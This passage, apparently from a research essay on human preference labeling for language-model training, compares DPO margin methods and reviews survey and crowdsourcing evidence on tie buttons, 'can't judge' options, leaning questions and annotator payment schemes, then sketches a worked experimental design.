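Khorasani and colleagues also compared several ways of using strength ratings in training. They used HelpSteer3-Preference without its ties, which made up 2,160 of 38,459 training records (5.6%). The table shows how often each method beat plain DPO on 800 prompts, with 95% confidence intervals. A figure of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Use of preference strength | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
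|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-margin DPO | Margin proportional to the rating | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| ODPO | Margin based on the rating | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| MMPO | Graded targets | 49.1% (45.8–52.4) | 45.8% (42.4–49.2) |
| SimPO | None | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| The researchers' best method | Margin, adjusted for prompt and length | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

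Simple margins made no clear difference to the smaller model. On the larger model, fixed margins helped a little, and graded targets did worse than ignoring strength. SimPO, which uses no strength ratings but adjusts for response length, beat all three on that model.

The paper's best method won easily, but it makes three changes at once. It adds a margin for strength, divides each score by the length of the response, and learns how sensitive the penalty should be for each kind of prompt. Without the learned adjustment, its win rate on the larger model fell to 56.6%, slightly below SimPO's. The strength ratings may contribute to the full method's success, but these figures don't show how much. Shuffling the ratings among the training pairs and repeating the experiment would isolate their effect.

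The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from training, since each model was trained only once. The researchers also didn't fully retune the competing methods. Together with Meta's decision to drop margins from Llama 3 as its data grew, the results suggest that a simple margin helps only slightly, if at all.

### Could the tests detect lost preferences?

Training on ties could raise a reward model's overall accuracy even if the model can no longer predict slight preferences. Suppose a fifth of the test pairs have a slightly better response and the rest have a clear winner. If training on ties lowers accuracy on the slight preferences from 60% to 50%, which is no better than chance, and raises accuracy on the clear ones from 80% to 83%, overall accuracy would still rise from 76% to 76.4%.

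The experiments on ties mostly report averages of this kind:

| Experiment | What made a pair a tie | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | The closest automatic scores | Automatic scores for translations |
| Chen and colleagues, summarization | A small gap in a DPO model's scores | An automatic judge's preferences |
| *TODO*, UltraFeedback | Equal GPT-4 scores | Pairs with a winner, GPT-4 grades and standard tests |
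| *TODO*, Arena | Votes by visitors | Pairs with a winner and GPT-4 grades |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Simulation from a reward model | Pairs with a winner |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | Model annotators, or ties found in existing data | Alignment benchmarks |
| Cho and colleagues | A small gap in the scores of the model being trained | Mostly a reward model's preferences |

Only Arena's ties came from people who pressed a tie button, and nobody asked those visitors which response they would have chosen without it. In the other experiments, no one could report a weak preference as a tie. The results can show whether a formula handles close pairs well, but not whether offering the button loses information.

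Such losses are even harder to see when a model is the judge. In Khorasani and colleagues' comparisons, a response won if the reward model scored it more than a millionth of a point higher. Almost every comparison was therefore a forced choice, and the results can't show which wins people would have noticed.

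## How should the option be worded, placed, followed up and paid for?

Few labeling projects have tested different designs for a no-opinion option, so most of the evidence on wording, placement and follow-up questions comes from surveys. Evidence on payment comes from crowdsourcing and, more recently, from preference labeling itself.

### A visible button or a way to skip

People rarely say they don't know unless the option is visible. In *Emulating Interviewers in an Online Survey*, de Leeuw, Hox and Scherpenzeel (2011) asked six yes-or-no questions about medical research, such as whether scientists use embryos to study hereditary diseases. When the web page listed "don't know", people chose it for an average of 1.32 questions. When they could only click "continue" without answering, they skipped an average of 0.05. The gap was smaller by telephone, at 0.91 against 0.29, probably because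 it is easier to tell a person that you don't know. This fits Elkjær and Wlezien's finding that people online almost never skip questions.

*Presenting 'don't know' in web surveys* (Vis-Visschers, 2009) describes a laboratory test at Statistics Netherlands in which people thought aloud as they filled in a questionnaire. In one version, "don't know" appeared only after someone tried to skip a question, and in another it was a small button at the bottom of the screen. Only some people knew the option was there, so researchers couldn't tell whether someone who gave an answer had knowingly passed it up. Vis-Visschers advises against hiding the option and recommends placing it next to the other answers when a question requires knowledge that some people lack.

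*Handling Do-Not-Know Answers* (2016) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that an online survey had the least missing information when it showed no "don't know" option, let people skip questions, and politely followed up when they did. But a forced choice would leave even less missing, and a low number of blanks doesn't show that the answers reflect real opinions.

A tie needs its own button too. Wang and Krosnick studied telephone survey questions that compared two conditions, and found that data quality fell when they removed "about equally" and made people pick a side. This is the closest survey equivalent of removing a tie button. Suzer Gurtekin (2022) reports in *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys* that between 11% and 49% of telephone respondents choose a middle answer when they hear it but wouldn't volunteer it.

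### A screening question or an option in the list

Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on “Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls”*, suggests leaving out the no-opinion option only if nearly everyone can be expected to have a view. When in doubt, he assumes they don't.

Asking annotators on every pair whether they have a preference would add a click to each judgment, and McClendon and Alwin found that screening questions like this didn't generally make survey answers more reliable. A project could instead ask each annotator once per subject whether she can check, for example, legal claims or Python code, then send her only the pairs she can judge. She would still need a "can't judge" button for individual pairs.

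The exact wording of a no-opinion option may matter less than whether people can see the option. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes an experiment in which about 1,000 people could answer "not sure" and another 1,000 could answer "don't know". The two groups used the option at similar rates.

### One button or several

Groeneman also recommends separating people who have thought about an issue and hold a middle position from those who haven't thought about it. In preference labeling, this means separate buttons for "about equal" and "can't judge", since developers should handle the two answers differently. We don't yet know whether annotators would use the two buttons accurately.

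"Both bad" should be a separate checkbox, so that an annotator can tick "neither is acceptable" and still choose A.

Requiring a written reason for every no-opinion answer would discourage annotators from using the option to save effort, but it would also make guessing quicker for honest annotators who can't decide. If every answer required a reason, including A and B, neither guessing nor abstaining would save effort. Choosing from a short list of reasons would take less time than filling in a text box, though there is little direct evidence on either from surveys or labeling studies.

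### Asking which way someone leans

A two-step design accepts "no preference" and then asks which response the person leans toward. This could recover weak preferences, but it could also record a preference where the person has none.

Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, surveyed 663 adults in North Carolina online. They asked whether people favored more trade agreements like NAFTA, with "neutral" as one of the answers, and 51% chose it. Among the rest, opponents slightly outnumbered supporters and felt more strongly. They then pressed the neutral group to pick a side. With those answers added, a majority favored the agreements.

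Cobb and Nance consider this majority artificial. About three-quarters of those who never thought about trade had taken no side at first. Among people who thought about it often, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one.

A majority for one side is almost inevitable once everyone has to choose. With 24% in favor, 25% against and 51% neutral, supporters need just over half of the neutral group to win. Supporters started slightly behind, so the neutral group must have leaned toward trade overall for them to win. That could reflect a weak preference, or a reaction to wording such as "free trade". Everyone got the same version of the question, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

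The researchers also compared the answers with people's voting plans. Nearly 70% of those who leaned toward trade agreements planned to vote for the Senate candidate who opposed the agreements. This mismatch does not show that the leanings were meaningless, because considered opinions were also unrelated to voting plans. Among people who had thought about trade at least occasionally, 61% of supporters and 61% of opponents planned to vote for the pro-trade candidate.

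### Does a leaning measure anything?

Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, used four national surveys to test whether asking people in the middle which way they leaned made answers better predictors of related opinions, such as how much the government should spend on the military. The leaning question never improved the predictions and made them worse in one survey. Leaving it out cut the time for three topics from about 57 seconds to 48. Asking people who had picked a side how strongly they felt, with three levels to choose from, was more useful.

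But each of these questions was about one thing, such as a president or a budget. Malhotra and colleagues warn that their advice may not apply to American party identification, which involves attitudes toward two parties. Independents who lean toward a party vote much like its weak supporters. Preference labeling also involves two things, so annotators' leanings may be more informative than survey respondents' leanings.

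The wording of the follow-up may matter too. De Leeuw and colleagues asked people whether they leaned toward yes, leaned toward no or really didn't know. On the web, this reduced "don't know" answers from 1.32 to 0.51 per person, while the reliability of the six answers (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. By telephone, reliability fell from 0.56 to 0.49. They conclude that the follow-up didn't produce more guessing. But reliability fell in both groups that were explicitly offered the option, where follow-ups were most common, so the added answers were probably a little noisier.

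In *The Effect of Probing “Don’t Know” Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse*, Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017) found that following up "don't know" responses turned about half of them into answers, but these were poorer measures of people's attitudes. In face-to-face interviews with 4,470 people in Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal, they randomly chose three-quarters to be asked, after any "don't know", for the answer closest to their view.

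The loss was greatest on questions about attitudes to welfare. Many people who got the follow-up chose "neither agree nor disagree", and for several questions Kuha and colleagues couldn't rule out that the new answers were unrelated to the attitude. The loss was smaller for estimates of facts, such as the unemployment rate. They advise against such follow-ups for questions like theirs, and suspect that without a middle answer, people might have chosen at random.

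A labeling project should therefore keep "still no preference" as an answer to the leaning question. It should also ask that question for only a sample of pairs, because an extra step after every "no preference" could teach annotators to avoid that button.

### Storing and weighting a leaning

The software should store the first answer and the leaning in separate fields, so that "No preference, leans toward A" isn't recorded as "A is slightly better". Malhotra and colleagues found that treating people who leaned toward a side like people who had weakly picked it didn't improve the data and may have harmed it in one survey.

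Repeated labels can show how much weight a leaning deserves. Suppose that people who lean toward a response choose it 60% of the time when they have to pick a winner later. A training target of 0.6 for that response then matches what they would do. In the standard penalty,

0.6 of a vote for A + 0.4 of a vote for B = 0.2 of a vote for A + 0.8 of a tie

The tie part is appropriate if the annotator first clicked "about equal". If she clicked "can't judge", the developer should keep only the 0.2 of a vote or leave the pair out. If people choose the response they leaned toward only half the time, the leaning adds no information.

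### Leaning or certainty

Asking annotators how sure they are gives different information from asking which way they lean. Suppose an annotator suspects that B gives better legal advice but can't check it. A leaning question records "B", the same answer as for a slight preference for B's style. A choice followed by "how sure are you?" records "B, not sure", so the developer knows to find a lawyer.

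A confidence question after a forced choice can misrepresent a tie. An annotator who is certain that two responses are equally good still has to name a winner and then say how sure she is of it. If she answers "not sure", she looks as if she couldn't judge the responses. Offering a tie first and then asking everyone how sure they are would avoid this, but would add one click.

Some evidence for confidence ratings comes from crowdsourcing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) found that workers' answers were more often correct when the workers said they were surer. Shah and Zhou offered only a few confidence levels because people find exact probabilities hard to judge. Their tasks had correct answers, so the result doesn't show that confidence ratings work as well for matters of taste.

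### Double or nothing

Workers who earn a fixed amount per answer have no financial reason to admit uncertainty. Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule that gives them a reason to skip questions they are unsure about. The employer hides check questions with known answers among the others. In one example with three check questions, the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer to a check question doubles it, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

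Suppose the reward stands at m and the worker believes her answer has a probability p of being right. Her expected reward is

- if she answers: p × 2m + (1 − p) × 0 = 2pm
- if she skips: m

Answering is better only when 2p is greater than 1, meaning she is more than 50% sure. At 70% she expects 1.4m, and at 40% she expects 0.8m. If her chances on the other questions are independent, they multiply both amounts equally and don't change the decision.

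The rule also pays little for guessing. A worker who guesses at random on three two-choice questions has a one-in-eight chance of earning 80 cents, so she can expect 10 cents on average, the same as she would get for skipping all three. If the employer instead split the 80 cents equally among the questions and paid for each correct answer, she could expect 40 cents.

With only two possible answers, however, a 50% threshold gives workers no reason to skip, because the more likely answer is always at least 50% likely. An employer who wants workers to skip close calls needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 75%, each correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and answering raises a worker's expected earnings only if she is more than 75% certain. The rule also assumes that workers maximize their average earnings. A worker who dislikes risk might skip at 80% certainty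 to protect what she has already earned.

Shah and Zhou compared three designs in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, with 945 completed assignments. Workers who could skip questions made fewer errors on the ones they attempted than workers who had to answer everything. In the five multiple-choice tasks, their majority votes were also usually more accurate, often with half as many errors or fewer, for similar or lower pay. But the workers who could skip were also paid under the new rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

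### Why this fails without a correct answer

Shah and Zhou's rule requires every question to have one correct answer, which many comparisons lack. If a company decides that A is the right answer about the unreliable brother and then applies the rule, it is paying annotators to guess its opinion.

Suppose an annotator firmly prefers B but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company chose A. Her expected pay is 1.2m if she answers A, m if she skips and 0.8m if she answers B, so under this rule her honest answer has the lowest expected pay.

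One alternative is to check annotators only on pairs where almost everyone would agree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find pairs with a near-certain winner, which experts can then review. Annotators who do well enough on these "golden questions" get a bonus. The questions should look like ordinary pairs so that annotators don't save their effort for the checks.

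Liu, Cai and colleagues compared such golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, using 90 annotators on Prolific. Passing the golden questions predicted accuracy on the other pairs better than passing the attention checks did. This shows that golden questions help identify careful annotators, but it doesn't show that the bonus makes people more careful. Clear pairs also can't show whether someone uses a tie button honestly on close ones.

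### Paying for consistency or agreement

*How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, proposes showing annotators some pairs twice to check whether their choices are consistent. This avoids penalizing someone whose taste differs from an expert's. The researchers calculate that comparing annotators with an expert would take roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four datasets, which is impractical if each annotator labels about 1,000 pairs a week.

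In their model, an annotator who judges a pair carelessly agrees with herself half the time. An annotator who is careful on 90% of pairs and contradicts herself on 5% of those would agree with herself 90.5% of the time. If she were careful on only 60%, the figure would be 77%.

Judging annotators by how often they agree with themselves on repeated pairs is unfair to people with no preference if they are forced to choose. A careful annotator who has no preference on 20% of pairs, and chooses at random on those, will agree with herself 90% of the time. Someone who has a preference on every pair but carelessly answers 20% of them at random will get the same score. A tie button helps the careful annotator, but someone who clicks "tie" on everything would be perfectly consistent, so the company also needs golden questions, which have known answers.

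Liu and colleagues also compared two kinds of bonus. If pay rises steadily with the agreement rate, quadrupling the number of checks reduces the loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter of its original size. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the same increase reduces the loss only to a little under half.

Another approach, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a way to reward honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. The scoring has to do more than give a bonus for matching the majority, because that would pay people with unusual tastes to hide them.

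Peer prediction's guarantees depend on strong assumptions. One common assumption is that everyone starts with the same beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this unrealistic and argues that it is unnecessary when the group is large and varied. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional methods also assume people value each extra point of score equally. That assumption fails when a company pays a bonus only for scores above a cutoff.

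For most projects, hourly pay with a modest bonus for golden questions is easier to explain and doesn't reward quick skips. Annotators should earn the same for a considered "can't judge" as for a choice.

### A worked design

Suppose a company is about to label 50,000 pairs and wants to know whether a no-opinion option would help. It picks 1,000 pairs at random and hires 40 annotators by the hour. Each annotator labels 125 pairs by forced choice in one week and 125 different pairs in another week with the buttons "A", "B", "about equal" and "can't judge". A coin toss decides which version comes first. Ten different people judge each pair, five in each version.

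A week after each version, the annotator judges 50 of its pairs again with the same buttons, half of them with left and right swapped. The company also selects up to ten other pairs for which she named no winner and asks her to choose between A and B on two later occasions. The leaning question follows a random half of her no-winner answers. Each week includes ten golden questions. The week with four buttons also includes ten pairs of near copies, which differ only in a few synonyms, to check whether she uses "about equal" when she should. Each annotator makes about 400 judgments in total.

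| Comparison | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between first and repeated choices, with and without the extra buttons | Higher with the buttons | The buttons remove empty answers |
| | The same | The buttons remove preferences about as firm as the rest |
| Two later forced choices on pairs where the annotator named no winner | They match about half the time | She had no preference |
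| | They mostly match | She had a weakly held preference or a habit, such as choosing the longer response |
| Repeats in the original and swapped order | Less agreement after swapping | She favors one side of the screen |
| A leaning and the later forced choices | They match 60% of the time | A target of 0.6 suits leanings |
| Share of votes for each response in the two versions | One response gains when the buttons disappear | People who would name no winner don't split like the others |

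Suppose 15% of answers name no winner when the buttons are available, and annotators who name one repeat their choice 85% of the time. If everyone in the 15% would otherwise flip a coin, agreement should be about 80% under forced choice and 85% with the buttons. If their preferences are as firm as everyone else's, agreement should be 85% in both versions. With 2,000 repeats per version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points, or somewhat more if the buttons affect some annotators much more than others.

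The company needs both the repeated comparisons and the "can't judge" and "about equal" buttons, because neither alone can distinguish a labeler who wavers from one who has no preference. It should also analyze each subject separately, since the option might remove guesses about law but real preferences about tone. If labelers who answer "can't judge" later choose at random, but those who answer "about equal" don't, training should treat the two answers differently.

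Quick no-winner answers late in a session suggest satisficing if the responses differ a lot, but they are reasonable for near copies.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items can be informative, but they do not specify how many a project needs. The company could also train one reward model on each version's labels and test both on new pairs, reporting results separately for slight and clear preferences. Five thousand labels per version may be too few to reveal a difference. If so, the company could keep both versions running for part of the main project.
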